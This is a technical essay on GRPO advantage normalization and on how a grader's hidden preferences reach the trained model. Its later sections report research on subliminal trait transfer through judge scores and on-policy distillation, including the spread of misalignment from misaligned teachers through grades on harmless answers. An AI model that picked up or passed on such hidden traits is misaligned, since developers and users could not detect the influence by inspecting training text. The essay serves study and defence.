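When questions differ in difficulty, putting a dataset's average pass rate into the formula underestimates the share of groups with zero variance. For example, if a policy always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half, its average pass rate is 0.5, but every group has zero variance.

In May 2026, Nie, Wu and colleagues measured this problem while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps (*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*). With four rollouts per question, 69% of 800 groups had zero variance, more than twice the 32% predicted from the model's average accuracy. In about 55% of the groups every answer was wrong, and in 14.5% every answer was right. The advantages are zero in both cases, so they lose the distinction, which is worth about half a bit per group. These shares come from a single run and may differ in others.

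The paper then compares normalized advantages with fixed ones. The fixed advantages are +1 for every pass and −1 for every failure, so they produce an update even when all the verdicts in a group agree. The normalized version divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, but the paper calls it DrGRPO, which usually refers to a variant without that division.

| Rollouts per question | Untrained model | Normalized advantages | Fixed advantages |
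|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.5% | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 25.5% | 81.7% | 85.8% |

Each figure for a trained model is an average over seven runs, except the one for fixed advantages with eight rollouts, which is an average over five. The recovery with eight rollouts is consistent with zero-variance groups having hindered training.

The size of the effect is less convincing. In a separate test on 200 questions of the same kind, with random sampling and answers of up to 512 tokens, the untrained model already scored 81.4%. One model trained with normalized advantages scored 85.3%, and one trained with fixed advantages scored 93.2%. So much of the 45-point difference in the main test probably comes from learning to give answers in the expected form or length. On MATH-500 with eight rollouts, normalized advantages did slightly better, at 32.3% against 29.3% over three runs each.

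An update from an all-wrong group can help because making wrong answers less likely leaves more probability for right ones, but the group contains no right answer for the policy to learn from. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 17.4% both before and after training with fixed advantages.

### Continuous scores and magnified gaps

Continuous scores almost eliminate zero-variance groups, because several rollouts rarely get exactly the same number. Even with only five equally common grades, the chance that four independent rollouts all tie is 0.8%, compared with 12.5% for evenly split binary verdicts. But if the answers are equally good, their scores differ only because of the grader's errors, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies those errors.

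Suppose a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. In one group, the answers differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.194, so the scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and error contributes about 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 to a typical advantage. In another group, all the answers are equally good, so the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05. A typical advantage there is about 1, and all of it is error. Dividing scores by their group's standard deviation makes errors four times as influential in the group where the answers are equally good. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, errors would have the same influence in both groups.

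A binary verdict would have produced no update from the second group. Zero variance is sometimes the right result, and a finer reward can turn a group with no training signal into one with a misleading signal. If the judge in the running example prefers courteous endings, and eight equally wrong answers differ only in courtesy, GRPO trains the policy on courtesy as strongly as it would on correctness.

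Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes how the earlier findings on reward variance apply. Razin and colleagues found that compressing a reward model's scores without changing their order slowed learning. If compression shrinks all the gaps in a group by the same factor, GRPO reverses it completely. The combined reward that Tao and colleagues tested limits failed answers to scores between −0.05 and 0.05. In a group where every answer fails, standard GRPO would stretch that range to the usual size. The limit would keep the range narrow only in groups that also contain passing answers.

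### Restoring the spread

The simplest remedy is to drop the division and only subtract the group mean, as Gao and colleagues note the variant Dr. GRPO does. The advantages in the running example then range from +0.40 to −0.35 again, and shrinking the gaps between scores a hundredfold shrinks the advantages by the same factor. This keeps trivial differences small, but it also keeps real differences small when the scores are on a compressed scale, and it gives hard questions less weight.

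*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size. The division makes steps larger on questions whose rewards vary little, where the update would otherwise be small. This is a good reason to keep it when pass/fail verdicts are reliable, because a rare pass is informative. The argument is weaker for a noisy continuous score, which may vary little because the answers are about equally good.

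A compromise is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. All groups in a batch then share the same divisor, so their relative weights are the same as without any division. *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo et al., 2026) used this method to train models to reason more briefly. It cut off long answers, so passes were rare, and early in training more than half of the groups had no passing rollouts. Under standard GRPO, the squared advantages in a group of 16 add up to 16 whether one rollout passes or eight do, so a single pass gets a very large advantage. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead lowered the largest advantage from 3.75 to 1.88. It also kept accuracy on AMC, a mathematics competition, above 10%, while accuracy with standard normalization fell below 5% partway through training, although this was a single comparison on an unusual task.

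Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRPO*, objected that the rewards [0, 0, 1, 1] and [0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51] produce identical advantages of −1 and +1. They divide by μ(1 − μ) instead of the standard deviation, where μ is the group's mean reward. The advantages are then ±2 in the first group and ±0.04 in the second. For pass/fail verdicts, μ(1 − μ) is the variance, so the difference between passes and failures gets the same weight in every mixed group. The method needs rewards between 0 and 1, and it fails when a group's rewards are all close to 0 or all close to 1. Two rewards of 0.001 and 0.003, for example, get advantages of about ±0.5.

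MaxRL (Tajwar et al.) divides each reward's difference from the group mean by that mean instead of by the standard deviation. At a pass rate of 0.1, a pass gets +9 and a failure −1. With very large groups, the gradient of a question's pass rate p is weighted by 1/p, so training maximizes the logarithm of the pass rate, just as supervised learning maximizes the log-probability of a correct answer. Unlike dividing by the standard deviation, this does not give an easy question more weight as its pass rate approaches 1.

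The number of rollouts limits the weight on hard questions, however. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives this weight as (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))/p, where p is the pass rate and G is the number of rollouts per question, so it never exceeds G − 1. With eight rollouts and a pass rate of 0.01, the weight is 6.8 instead of 100, the value of 1/p.

Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. On four tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO when the models had one attempt at each problem. With many attempts and a perfect checker, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate. When they trained a small model repeatedly on GSM8K, MaxRL improved more slowly at first and overtook GRPO only after about 30 epochs. MaxRL works only with pass/fail verdicts, and a group with no passing rollout still produces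 no update.

| Method | Divisor | Advantages if all gaps in a group shrink a hundredfold | Verdict weight at p = 0.1, relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group's standard deviation | Unchanged | 60% |
| Dr. GRPO | None | A hundredth as large | 36% |
| TRiMS | Batch's standard deviation | About a hundredth as large | 36% |
| TreeRPO | μ(1 − μ) | A hundredth as large, if the mean stays the same | 100% |
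| MaxRL | Group's mean | For verdicts only | 180% |

(The last column gives the weight on the difference between the average gradients of passes and failures, for large groups.)

### Restoring the level

None of these divisors restores information about the group's average reward, because all five methods subtract it. According to Nie and colleagues, DAPO, another variant of GRPO, replaces zero-variance groups by sampling until it has enough groups with both passes and failures. At a pass rate of 0.1, it generates an average of 2.9 groups of four, or 1.8 groups of eight, for each one it keeps. This fills the batch with useful groups, but the policy still learns nothing from the discarded ones, and training shifts towards questions of medium difficulty.

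Another approach, *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), replaces the group mean with a second network's estimate of the policy's chance of solving each question. The advantage is the verdict minus that estimate. If the network predicts a 90% chance of success, a failure gets an advantage of −0.9 even if every other rollout also fails, so one rollout per question is enough. The network learns its estimates from earlier verdicts rather than from the current group.

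With a 7-billion-parameter model, SPPO averaged 58.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 57.4% for GRPO with eight rollouts. The difference is small, but SPPO reached GRPO's best result 5.9 times faster. SPPO depends on good predictions, because a prediction that is too high for a question penalizes failures too strongly and rewards passes too weakly.

### Several rewards at once

Normalization can also hide differences between rewards for separate goals. Suppose a rollout can earn one point for a correct answer and one for the requested format. In a group of two, if one rollout earns nothing, the other gets a normalized reward of +1 whether it earns one point or both.

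*SAW* (2026) describes a remedy called GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. The rollout with both points now gets +2, and the one with a single point gets +1. GDPO then normalizes these sums across the whole batch, which keeps the difference between the two groups.

Normalizing each reward separately also changes the balance between the goals. If one of eight rollouts is correct and six have the right format, the correct rollout gets +2.65 for correctness, while each correctly formatted rollout gets only +0.58 for format. This usefully emphasizes the rare success, but it also gives a noisy reward with tiny gaps between scores as much influence as a reliable one.

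### When a developer scales the reward

A developer who wants some questions to count more than others may multiply the rewards on those questions. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., November 2026) shows that GRPO cancels any such multiplier. The goal in the paper is to train a policy to succeed at least once in k attempts, which calls for multiplying the rewards on each question by k(1 − p*)^(k−1), where p* is the success rate of the best policy for that goal. For k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 when p* is 0.1 and 0.5 when p* is 0.5, so the rewards on the harder question should count almost six times as much. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each question's rewards, which the multiplier scales by the same factor as the rewards, so the advantages do not change.

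Matrenok and colleagues suggest applying the multiplier after normalization or dropping the division. If training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, developers can instead vary the penalty's strength by question.

Normalization does not undo changes to the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. For instance, squaring the scores in the running example widens the gap between A and B relative to the gap between G and H. Matrenok and colleagues used a nonlinear transformation with GRPO on programming tasks, where the reward was the share of tests passed. Compared with ordinary training, this slightly lowered accuracy on single attempts but improved results when the model had many attempts.

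Binary rewards have only one gap, the one between pass and fail, and group-relative normalization removes its size. Changing the rewards for passing and failing from 1 and 0 to 10 and −3 therefore leaves every advantage the same.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Subtracting the group mean normally leaves the direction of the average update unchanged. The proof assumes that one rollout does not affect another's reward, which is false if the grader rewards diversity. Suppose the two rollouts in a group each get the same bonus for differing from each other. Subtracting the mean removes the bonus, so the policy gets no incentive to vary its answers.

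Gao and colleagues calculated how much of such a pairwise bonus survives in larger groups. With K rollouts, GRPO keeps a share of (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)), which is one third for four rollouts, three sevenths for eight, and always less than one half. A rollout that differs from the others raises their bonuses as well as its own, and subtracting the group mean then penalizes it for the increase in theirs. Removing the division by the standard deviation does not help.

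They tested this on survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, where the policy had to match a given country's distribution of answers. The reward penalized rollouts for giving the same answer as others in their group. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, bases each rollout's advantage on how much including it changes the group's mean reward. The table shows the squared error on new questions.

| Method | 2 rollouts | 8 rollouts |
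|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| GRPO without division | 0.491 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.077 |

With two rollouts, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer and ended up further from people's opinions than the untrained model. Dividing by the standard deviation gave nearly the same error, 0.508. Team-GRPO's results show that the reward contained the information needed to match the distribution, but GRPO's baseline removed it.

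### Rewards for each step

Normalizing process rewards requires choosing which steps to compare. (On-policy distillation avoids this choice by using each token's reward directly as its advantage.) One option is to pool all the steps from every rollout in a group. Suppose a group contains answer D, whose steps scored 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a flawless four-step solution. The eight scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each correct step gets a normalized reward of +0.58 and each faulty step gets −1.73.

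Pooling preserves the difference between correct and faulty steps, but programs often obscure it afterwards by crediting each step with the sum of its own normalized mark and all later ones. D's correct first step then gets −2.31, while the flawless solution's first step gets +2.31, even though the two steps might be identical. Such sums also grow with the number of steps, which contributed to the collapse in Gernitis's experiment.

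Yang and colleagues compare only steps that continue the same text. Their program samples eight versions of the first step, eight continuations of each version, and eight continuations of each of those. A checker judges the finished answers, and every earlier step gets the average reward of its continuations. Each set of eight alternatives forms its own group.

In such a tree, subtracting each group's mean discards only the average reward for the whole question. A group's mean is the reward of the step it continues, and the program compares that step with its own alternatives one level up. The differences are sampled estimates of the step advantages that Jia and colleagues recommend, so along each rollout they add up to the verdict minus the question's average.

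Dividing each group by its own standard deviation would break this sum, because every group would have a different scale. It would also magnify small differences between steps. Two opening steps that lead to success 49% and 51% of the time would get −1 and +1, even though sampling error could easily explain the gap. Yang and colleagues therefore use their divisor μ(1 − μ), which keeps such differences small but still varies from group to group. They also discard groups whose rewards differ by 0.1 or less.

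The tree-based method averaged 2.9 percentage points higher than GRPO across four mathematics tests, and its answers were 18% shorter. But a full tree contains up to 512 finished answers per question, while GRPO had eight, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the normalization from that of the additional verdicts.

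## Whether a grader's hidden preferences pass through each kind of reward

In the running example, a pass/fail verdict hides the judge's bonus for courtesy, so one might expect a narrow reward to screen out most of a grader's quirks. One might also expect the opposite, because a quirk takes little information to convey. Naming one animal out of twelve takes only 3.6 bits, and even a short training run can supply thousands of bits, so every reward format should have room for it.

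To test whether a grader's hidden preferences reach the model it trains, researchers use preferences unrelated to the training task. Such preferences can pass through text, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model chose cats in 91.1% of its answers after training on number lists from a teacher with a hidden preference for cats. The rate was 3.1% before training and 2.9% after training on lists from an unbiased teacher. However, the teacher wrote those lists, and a number list can carry hundreds of bits. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the student, in these studies) writes the text and the grader only evaluates it.

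### Preference labels on number lists

Magistrali and colleagues used two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one as the student and one as the judge.

1. The student continued a short sequence of numbers in five different ways.
2. The judge computed the log-probability of each list twice, once with a system prompt telling it to love cats and once with a neutral prompt.
3. The list that gained most from the cat prompt became the preferred answer, and the one that gained least became the rejected answer.
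4. The student trained on these pairs with DPO, or simply imitated the preferred lists.

Another student trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and a control student trained on pairs from an unbiased judge. Multiple-choice questions then measured the probability each student gave to the target animal. The table shows the change relative to the control, apparently in percentage points. The last column is for a model that imitated lists written by a biased teacher.

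| Animal | DPO | DPO, labels swapped | Imitating preferred lists | Imitating a biased teacher's lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | +0.90 | +6.52 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | +1.98 | +1.40 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | +1.04 | +4.64 |

Magistrali and colleagues define the effect size as the gap between the normal and swapped students. With DPO, the gap is 13.34 for cats, 13.24 for lions and 1.36 for pandas. By this measure, labels transmit a love of cats or lions more strongly than a biased teacher's text does. But the text experiment has no swapped version, so its figures measure the effect in only one direction. Compared with the control alone, DPO on labels has a larger effect than text only for lions.

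A second round of labelling and training widened the gap for all three animals when the student imitated the preferred lists, for example from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions. With DPO, the second round narrowed the gap for all three, to only 0.18 for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that transfer depends on how strongly the judge favoured the animal before the biasing. The stated margins of error account for the choice of 50 test questions but not for variation between training runs, so chance could explain some of the inconsistency.

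The labels on the 30,000 pairs used in DPO could carry about 130,000 bits, based on the maximum of 4.3 bits per pair calculated earlier. The subtraction in step 3 probably matters more than the number of bits. It removes everything on which the biased and neutral judges agree, so the labels reflect almost nothing except the cat prompt. An ordinary judge's labels would mix its quirks with its other preferences.

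A preliminary experiment came closer to real one-bit labels. The student wrote two lists, and the judge chose the one that better matched its "inner preferences". If the preference had passed through, the student trained on the normal labels should have favoured the animal more than the student trained on swapped labels did on well over half of the questions. With a judge biased only by its system prompt, this happened on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but the student trained on swapped labels favoured cats more on every question, so the labels did affect the students, in the direction opposite to the judge's preference.

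Judges whose weights already contained the bias did better for lions (58% and 84%) and pandas (70% and 62%), but not for cats (0% and 2%). This experiment changed both the number of candidate lists and how the judge evaluated them, so it can't show that fewer bits weakened the transfer.

### Scores under GRPO

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a hidden preference also passes through a judge's scores in ordinary GRPO training. The students, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27. Valid lists could not contain the names of the animals being tested. The judge was a copy of the student that had been given a system prompt or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. The reward for each list was the log-probability that the judge assigned to it. Kim and Choi did not subtract a neutral score, so the judge's preference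 made up only a small part of the reward.

Training also changes a student for reasons unrelated to animals, such as learning the list format. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs, with the same starting weights and prompts but different judges. If one judge prefers elephants and the other tigers, the measure of transfer is

S = ½ · (change in B with the elephant judge − change in B with the tiger judge)

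Here B is the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 statements about favourite animals. Changes common to both students cancel out, which matters because they varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the transfer itself.

Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of biasing the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, giving 48 combinations, which they call cells. They excluded two cells because the untrained student wrote too few valid lists. Each of the other 46 had between 8 and 28 pairs of training runs. Transfer was statistically reliable in 17 cells at a false-discovery rate of 5%, so about one in twenty such findings should be a false alarm. One more cell narrowly missed that threshold, at 5.6%. All 18 results were in the direction of the judge's bias, and six came from number lists, which contain no letters.

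The effects were small. The average S in the 18 cells was 0.035, so the probability ratio between the two animal names differed by a factor of e^0.07 ≈ 1.07 between paired students. If one student were evenly split between elephants and tigers, the other would favour elephants by 51.7% to 48.3%. Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in 12 cells. In two of them, the choice of animal moved towards the judge's preference by less than one percentage point, and neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

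In one of the 18 cells, up to 18% of Qwen's lists early in training included words that hinted at an animal, such as "squishy" and "gooey". The judge that preferred slugs rewarded these words. The other 17 results remain reliable.

### Why some preferences pass and others don't

To a first approximation, one GRPO step changes S by

ΔS ≈ η · Σ d(c) · k(c)

The sum runs over the 256 lists in the step, and η is the learning rate. For each list c, d(c) is half the difference between the advantages the two judges would give it. The other factor, k(c), measures how much more likely the list becomes when the student's weights move towards preferring elephants.

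Suppose the elephant judge gives a list an advantage of +1.2 and the tiger judge gives it +1.0. The shared part, +1.1, cancels out and leaves d = +0.1. If k is +2, the list contributes +0.2 and moves the student towards elephants. If k is −2, the same d contributes −0.2 and moves the student towards tigers. The total depends on the covariance of d and k, which measures how far the lists that the elephant judge scores higher than the tiger judge does tend to be the ones linked to elephants inside the student.

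From this formula, Kim and Choi derive four stages, each of which can fail separately:

1. Emission: the judges' animals must affect their scores. This happened in 45 of the 46 cells. With invented words, judges favoured letters from their animal's name. With number lists, each animal shifted the judge's taste towards larger or smaller numbers.
2. Absorption: the lists that a judge favours must be linked to its animal inside the student, so that d and k are positively correlated.
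3. Transfer: the small pushes must add up over 80 steps, although the student's lists and the values of k change along the way.
4. Behaviour: the shift must reach the form of the name that the student would actually use in an answer, such as "Sloth" at the start of a sentence.

The best evidence for absorption comes from judges that differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning. For elephants and tigers, a judge whose correlation between d and k was −0.41 produced an S of −0.093, while one with a correlation of +0.42 produced an S of +0.092. Both judges had learned to prefer elephants, but one made its student prefer tigers. Across 48 combinations of judge and animal pair, the correlation between d and k, measured before training, correlated with S at 0.65.

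The account is much less useful for predicting individual results. A rule based on absorption was right 57% of the time about whether a cell would show reliable transfer, while always predicting no reliable transfer would have been right 61% of the time. The cell with the strongest absorption, +0.42, showed no reliable transfer.

The grader may be passing on something other than a preference. Kim and Choi retrained six cells with the judge prompted "You hate X" instead of "You love X", and again with a prompt that only mentioned the animal. The "love" prompt transferred in five cells, the "hate" prompt in three and the neutral prompt in two. When the "hate" prompt transferred, the student moved towards the animal the judge was told to hate. Much of the effect seems to come from having the animal's name in the judge's prompt.

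### Ranks instead of scores

Two cells, both with Llama students and the animals sloth and lemur, provide the most direct tests of the reward's format. In one, Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with the fixed values −3.5, −2.5 and so on up to +3.5, keeping their order. GRPO turns these into the same advantages as the win counts in the running example, from −1.53 to +1.53. The student was therefore trained on the judge's ranking of its lists but not on the gaps between their scores.

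In another test, both judges scored every list. Kim and Choi split each score into the two judges' average and the part on which they differed, then removed or doubled the difference. The table shows S for eight pairs of runs per condition.

| Reward | Fine-tuned judges, invented words | Prompted judges, numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | +0.073 | +0.089 |
| Ranks only | +0.060 | +0.095 |
| Difference between judges removed | −0.034 | +0.004 |
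| Difference between judges doubled | +0.118 | +0.045 |

Replacing scores with ranks made no detectable difference, and all eight pairs of students still moved in the judge's direction in both cells. However, given the usual variation between Llama runs, the test could have missed a loss of about half the effect.

Removing the difference between the judges eliminated the transfer, while the students moved almost as far from their starting policies as before. Without the difference, both students in a pair receive identical rewards, so only chance can separate them and the expected transfer is zero by design. Kim and Choi present the result as causal evidence that the difference carries the preference. It is a useful check that nothing else in the experiment produced the effect, but it doesn't show which feature of the scores matters. Doubling the difference did not reliably increase transfer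 in either cell.

In their discussion, Kim and Choi write that GRPO's normalization "keeps the spacing the trait acts on". Normalization does preserve the relative gaps between scores, but the rank test suggests that the preference can pass to the model without them, and Kim and Choi conclude elsewhere that it passes through the order of the scores. Replacing this judge's scores with a full ranking would therefore have discarded information without blocking the preference.

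### What a verdict might let through

Kim and Choi did not test pass/fail verdicts, but a rough calculation shows what to expect. Suppose a judge passes every answer whose score exceeds a threshold, the scores follow a bell curve, and a small quirk is unrelated to the rest of the score. The quirk changes the verdict only for answers close to the threshold, but for those it turns a failure into a pass or the reverse. With large groups, the share of the quirk's average push that survives is

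φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the pass rate, z is the threshold in standard deviations from the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The share is 80% when half of the answers pass, 58% when a tenth pass and 27% when one in a hundred passes. Individual updates would be noisier, but a verdict at a middling threshold would transmit most of the quirk.

Pass/fail verdicts protect better against a grader's hidden preferences when few answers score near the threshold. In the running example, the pass mark is 0.60, the lowest passing score is 0.70 and the highest failing score is 0.50, so a bonus of 0.05 for courtesy changes no verdict. An automatic checker that examines only the final result gives no credit for courtesy. The protection comes from the gap around the pass mark in the first case and from what the checker examines in the second, so a judge's one-bit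 verdicts on many borderline answers would not provide it.

### Plenty of bits, but the wrong judge

Each of Kim and Choi's training runs had 80 steps of 32 groups, or 2,560 groups of eight lists. The table shows the maximum amount of information that different kinds of reward could carry in such a run.

| Reward for each group of eight | Bits per group | Bits per run |
|---|---|---|
| One pairwise label | 1 | 2,560 |
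| Best and worst list | 5.8 | 14,900 |
| Eight verdicts | 8 | 20,500 |
| Full ranking | 15.3 | 39,000 |

The number of bits clearly did not limit the transfer of the judge's preference to the student. One bit can specify which of two animals the judge prefers, and someone with copies of both judges could identify the one in use from the first group the two judges ranked differently. The student received up to 39,000 bits of ranking information and typically showed a 7% change in a probability ratio.

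No cell showed reliable transfer when Qwen judged Llama's lists and Llama judged Qwen's, although the judges' animals still affected their scores in 45 of the 46 cells and the students still moved a long way from their starting policies. The precision-weighted average S fell from 0.016 to 0.002. The format and the ceiling on information were the same, but the judges expressed their preferences through different lists. On the same lists, the score differences that the animals caused in another model's judge correlated at most 0.12 with those in the student's own judge.

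Kim and Choi got similar results with larger judges of 8 billion parameters, which they tried in eight cells where transfer had been reliable. The average S fell from 0.041 with the student's own model as judge to −0.007 with a larger model from the same family and 0.012 with one from the other family. Part of this drop probably comes from the choice of cells, since results selected for being strong tend to be weaker when repeated.

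Training on a teacher's text has a similar requirement. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that this training passes on the teacher's bias mainly when the teacher and student start from the same weights. In the paper's account, the student learns a steering vector, a direction in its internal activations that shifts its behaviour in the same way as the teacher's bias.

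Using a judge from a different model family may therefore prevent some accidental transfer, but it doesn't protect against quirks that are visible in the answers. A judge biased toward courtesy can reward courteous sentences directly, whatever model it is built on, just as Viswanathan and colleagues' reward model rewarded hedging.

### Rude and harsh judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that matter more for safety. They told one judge in its prompt that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and told the paired judge that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only lists of numbers or invented words. Each of the twelve cells had 40 pairs of runs.

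At the end of training, six cells showed reliable transfer, four in the judge's direction and two against it. The effect was strongest in Qwen students writing invented words, where the student with the harsh judge described itself as harsher than its partner described itself. The average gap was 0.95 times the standard deviation between pairs of runs, which measures how consistent the effect was across runs, not how harsh the student became. The students' implied choices between descriptions of themselves moved in the judge's direction in three cells, by at most one percentage point.

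Kim and Choi suggest testing judges before training by measuring emission and absorption on a sample of the student's own answers. Of these twelve cells, the three with the weakest absorption showed no transfer at any point, and transfer in the other nine started in the direction that absorption predicted. But by the end of training, the correlation between absorption and transfer across the cells was only 0.14. The test could flag a risky combination of judge and student, but a good result wouldn't show that the judge is safe. Developers would also need to know which traits to look for.

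In most real training, a judge normally writes a rating or a verdict, but the reward in these experiments was the probability that the judge would have written the list itself. That probability directly reflects how a system prompt changes the judge's predictions, and a written rating may reveal much less. Magistrali and colleagues found weaker results with written choices, which fits this, though their results are preliminary. Kim and Choi also used students with fewer than 2 billion parameters and lists with no real purpose. Nobody has shown how strongly a hidden preference would compete with a meaningful task in a large model.

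### Teachers that grade every token

Hidden traits pass much more readily through the per-token rewards of on-policy distillation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used teachers with a favourite animal and students that shared the teachers' base models. After 5,024 rollouts, every student gave the target animal a higher probability than a matched control. The median increase was 9 to 31 percentage points for several animals. The effect peaked at 16 to 43 points after 20,000 to 60,000 rollouts.

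Kim and Choi's students wrote 20,480 lists per run, about four times as many as the 5,024 rollouts, yet their preferences changed far less. Both kinds of grader compute probabilities with a model closely related to the student. Kim and Choi added these up into one number per list and kept only its position relative to the rest of the group, while distillation passes on the value for every token. This denser reward may explain the larger change, but the models, training settings and measures of preference also differed, and distillation pulls the student directly towards the teacher's probabilities. The test proposed earlier, which compares per-token rewards with their totals, could separate these explanations if it used a biased teacher.

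Misaligned behaviour passes through per-token rewards too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers to a narrow range of questions, such as medical advice. These models then became teachers for students that started from the original, well-behaved versions. All the prompts in this second stage were harmless. The researchers compared three kinds of training:

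- The student imitated answers written by the teacher.
- The student matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in those answers.
- The student learned from its own answers by on-policy distillation.

On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than imitation did, and about as much as matching the full probabilities, even though the student never saw any text written by the teacher. With the teacher held fixed, changing the training data changed how much misalignment passed to the student, but the teacher determined which kinds of tasks the misalignment affected most.

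Inspecting the training text is therefore a poor safeguard, because the harmful influence lies in the grades the teacher gives to harmless answers. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment. An aligned teacher's grades also restored good behaviour in misaligned models.

### The bits a safe objective needs

A bad preference needs very little information, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a safe objective may need an impractical amount. They consider a designer who gives an AI system a fixed reward function r̂ that depends only on outcomes. The designer's true preferences are r*, and r̂ contains limited information about them. A very capable system then finds the policy that earns the most reward under r̂. To keep the average true value of the results above a safety threshold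 V, the reward function must satisfy

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/a) · D(V ‖ v)

Here a is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The number v is roughly the true value to expect from a system that optimizes an arbitrary goal, plus an allowance for variation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities V and v.

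If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If any particular outcome is attainable with a chance of one in a million, the reward function must then contain at least 4 million bits about the designer's preferences. For comparison, all the verdicts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training could have carried at most 5.3 million bits. If the chance is one in a billion, the minimum rises to 4 billion bits.

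The factor 1/a arises because knowing one safe outcome doesn't help if the system can't reach it. The designer in effect needs a list of safe outcomes long enough that at least one is likely to be reachable. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that runs an energy grid. A full description of one outcome, including all future data and logs, might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

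This is compatible with the experiments on hidden preferences. A judge's favourite animal takes little information to pass on, because it is a single choice and the student model already has the concept of, say, an elephant. A safe objective takes far more, because it has to cover every question on which a powerful system might otherwise go badly wrong. A developer who reduced the information in the reward to keep quirks out would therefore lose most of the information about what people want long before the reward carried too little to transmit a quirk, which needs only one bit.

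The size of the requirement depends heavily on the theorem's assumptions. The theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of all the others, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about whether another is. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes share the same value. They argue that the requirement stays large, but their argument assumes that similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. A broad category such as "the grid keeps running" could be attainable in almost every environment even if each exact sequence of events is not, and the factor 1/a would then be close to 1. The necessary information also doesn't have to come from rewards, because a reward model can draw on pretraining text, which contains a great deal about what people value.

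The theorem applies to a fixed objective that a system pursues without limit. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as people see what the system does, or limiting how strongly the system optimizes it. They prove that, under a mild condition, optimizing a reward function with any positive number of bits can improve on an uninformed policy if the system stays close enough to that policy. The usual drift penalty applies a similar limit.

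A drift penalty does little against a small hidden preference, because a model can pick up the preference while moving very little from its starting policy. All of Kim and Choi's main experiments included such a penalty. Qwen students that wrote number lists for prompted judges ended training with a divergence of 0.089 from their starting policy, about a tenth of the figure for the Llama students in the rank test. One of the Qwen students' six cells still showed reliable transfer.
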